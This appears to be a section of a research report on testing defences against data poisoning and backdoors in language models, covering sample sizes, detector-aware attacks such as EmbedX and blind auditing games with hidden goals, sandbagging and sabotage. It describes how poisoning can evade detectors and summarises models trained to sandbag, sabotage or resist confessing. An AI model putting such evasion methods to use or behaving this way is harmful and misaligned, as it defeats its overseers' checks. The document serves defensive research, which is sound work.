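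About 3,000 plants are enough to see that a survival rate of 0.1% isn't zero, but measuring it precisely takes many more. Ten survivors out of 10,000 would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. A hundred out of 100,000 would narrow this to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

These figures assume that each document passes or fails the filters independently. If the team writes 3,000 documents from 30 templates, and the filters treat every document from a template alike, it has run only 30 independent tests. If no documents survive, the upper limit on the survival rate would then be about 10% instead of 0.1%. The team should count templates and host pages as well as documents.

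The same formula applies to false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags fewer than 1% of clean models, the team needs to test 299 clean models with no false alarms. One false alarm raises the requirement to 473 models, and two raise it to 628. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% meets the 1% target but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 clean models without a false alarm, so the team should plan to test more than 299.

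Training 300 small models is feasible. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common estimate. The smallest standard setup in Souly and colleagues' study, a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens, would take about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or some 30 hours on one GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Training 300 such models would take about 9,000 GPU-hours, compared with more than 4 million GPU-hours for 300 models of the study's largest setup. A developer can bound its detector's false-alarm rate on small models, but then has to assume that large ones behave similarly.

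Estimating the detection rate also requires a reasonable number of poisoned models. If the team detects 8 out of 10 poisoned models, the true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, the range is 71% to 87%.

### Attacks designed around the detector

An attacker can run any published detector on a poisoned model before releasing it, and change the attack until the model passes. A test that uses only standard attacks therefore measures how well the detector works against people who don't know about it. The planting team should prepare one set of models without knowledge of the detectors and another with that knowledge, and report the results for each set separately.

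Jiang and colleagues tested Backdoor Token Unlearning against two attacks intended to make it fail. In the first, they poisoned 0.7% of a set of film reviews instead of 10%. The attack still succeeded 92.37% of the time without a defence, and between 38% and 97% of the time with six other defences. Backdoor Token Unlearning cut the success rate to 7.36% and hardly changed accuracy on clean reviews. The second attack used a more complex trigger, and succeeded 7.18% of the time against Backdoor Token Unlearning.

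These results are good, but both attacks were fairly mild. They made the backdoor harder to learn but didn't optimise the poison directly against the detector. Jiang and colleagues say they can't guarantee the method will work against more advanced attacks.

*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a more determined attacker, who publishes the model, controls its training, and constrains poisoned inputs to resemble clean ones inside the model. In two-dimensional plots of hidden states, the poisoned inputs formed a separate cluster without the constraints but mixed with the clean inputs when the constraints were applied. Any detector that looks for a separate cluster would therefore be much less effective against this attack.

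The constraints also weakened BEEAR, the defence that trains a model to resist the internal drift a trigger causes. After BEEAR, the attack succeeded 44.5% of the time without the constraints and 82% with them. Both rates are far higher than in BEEAR's own tests, perhaps because this attacker wanted the model to output a web link, the kind of goal BEEAR's developers had warned about.

Two simpler checks did no better. One removed tokens whose embedding vectors had unusual variance, and the attack still succeeded 72% to 86% of the time across five datasets. The other flagged words that made the text less predictable. It caught 18% to 74% of triggers, with false-alarm rates of 11% to 21%, and did worst when the triggers were common words.

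The attack in *EmbedX* requires control of training, so it is most relevant to downloaded models. A developer worried about its own web data should give the planting team only the powers an outsider would have.

Detection can also fail when the attacker changes only how strongly the model learns the poison. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors on RoBERTa classifiers, using two datasets and three kinds of trigger. Weaker and stronger versions of the poisoning each made backdoors harder to detect than ordinary poisoning did in 12 of the 18 combinations of detector, dataset and trigger. One detector, which classifies models by statistics of their weights, fell from 100% to 0% on a hate-speech dataset.

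On a standard benchmark, the same detectors had found 69% to 81% of backdoored models. The benchmark's models were all trained with a typical range of settings, and the weight classifier had learned from models in the same range. Strong poisoning moved the weights well outside that range. With weak poisoning, even the real trigger fitted the model's training poorly, so a search could test the trigger and fail to flag it. Yan, Mo and colleagues suggest training detectors on models with a range of poisoning strengths. For the exercise, this means varying the dose and the training settings, and fixing the detector's threshold before testing it on new settings.

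### What blind audits have found

Several groups have run the detection half of such an exercise, usually with fine-tuned models, as an auditing game in which one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. In 2025, Anthropic gave teams of human researchers a model with a secret goal. People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it 42% of the time. Searching the training data and using tools that interpret the model's hidden states were key to finding the goal. The 42% may be too high because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents.

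Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured the value of data access more directly. Their agent audited eight fine-tuned models with hidden harmful training and five harmless ones, 20 times each. The harmful datasets contained no single example that ordinary content moderation would catch. The agent could always compare the model with its version before fine-tuning when it had permission to question the models at all:

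| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Both, plus a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

An agent that could only question the models found almost nothing, because it didn't know what would activate the harmful behaviour. With the data, it could form a guess and test it. The detection rate with all tools depends heavily on the threshold. There were 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Allowing none cuts that detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%, while the fourth row hardly changes. Repeating audits on the same models can't replace testing more models. If a detector raised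 no alarms on five independent clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, likewise found that the data revealed more than conversations with the model. They trained Qwen models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name never discovered this with any of five questioning methods, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger it. When they knew the name, the best method worked 17% of the time.

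They then sampled 100 random training conversations from each of several datasets and had a language model rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poison. At 6.25% it was 3 of 5, and at 3.125% it was 1 of 3. The other two were clean each time, which is about 2% of the clean conversations in the sample.

Such a rater would be much less useful on pretraining data, where a small random sample would almost never contain poison. It could instead rate every document in a set of 260 million, but with a 2% false-alarm rate it would flag about five million clean ones. Lamerton and Roger also warn that subliminal methods might get past a rater entirely.

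Taylor and colleagues gave their detection team no training data. Two of the five models sandbagged, or performed below their real ability on a test, unless the prompt contained a kind of password. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and it recommended one of the real sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. In a second round of 80 hours, the team could also train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer sharply raised the missed sandbagger's scores, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

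This was a difficult test because the team training the models tried to cause mistakes. Even so, a person guessing by coin toss would get at most one model right 19% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of the detecting team's true accuracy. Taylor and colleagues say that their exercise can't provide quantitative guarantees.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had more success with an easier case. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, they trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours. Labeling each model by coin flip would get all five right about 3% of the time.

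The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent had produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and the harmless models also behaved oddly in some of them, so the few clear cases of sabotage did not stand out in the averages. The auditor found those cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A team looking for a rare backdoor should likewise keep its most extreme results and have somebody read them.

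Larger exercises would give stronger evidence. With 20 models, each equally likely to be clean or poisoned, a team would need to classify at least 15 correctly for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### Whether planted cases predict real ones

The exercise can measure misses because the planting team knows what it planted. That team also chooses what the detection team will face, and its choice can affect the result as much as the quality of the detectors does.

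In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through documents that described it and through conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models trained on documents. The tool helped only modestly on the models trained on conversations, and that gain largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession.

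Documents planted in a web crawl resemble the easier case. A detection team that does well in the exercise could therefore do much worse against poison in fine-tuning conversations, so a developer worried about both kinds of poison should plant both. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence on their own but didn't help the investigator, which might ignore or misread the evidence. The exercise should therefore test the developer's whole procedure, including the people who make the final decision.

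Tests on small models can also mislead. Earlier work found that a backdoor planted in one language carried over almost perfectly to other languages in larger models, but Li and colleagues report that this did not happen at all in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A developer who tested only small models would wrongly conclude that backdoors do not spread between languages, so at least a few runs should use a larger model.

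It is easier to generalise from failures in the exercise than from successes. If the pipeline lets through a kind of text that the planting team wrote in an afternoon, an adversary can get the same kind of text through. If the detectors miss a reliable backdoor that nobody tried to hide, there is little reason to trust them with a hidden one. A success shows only that the defences can handle that kind of poison, at that dose, from an adversary who knows what the planting team knew.

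The developer can rely less on its own ideas for attacks by including poison that other people made, such as Poison Fountain's text, and models that other people poisoned, such as Gaperon-8B. An outside group could also write some of the planted poison. None of these is a representative sample of real attacks, because nobody knows how much successful poison has gone unnoticed, so the developer can't use the test results to estimate how likely an existing model is to be poisoned.
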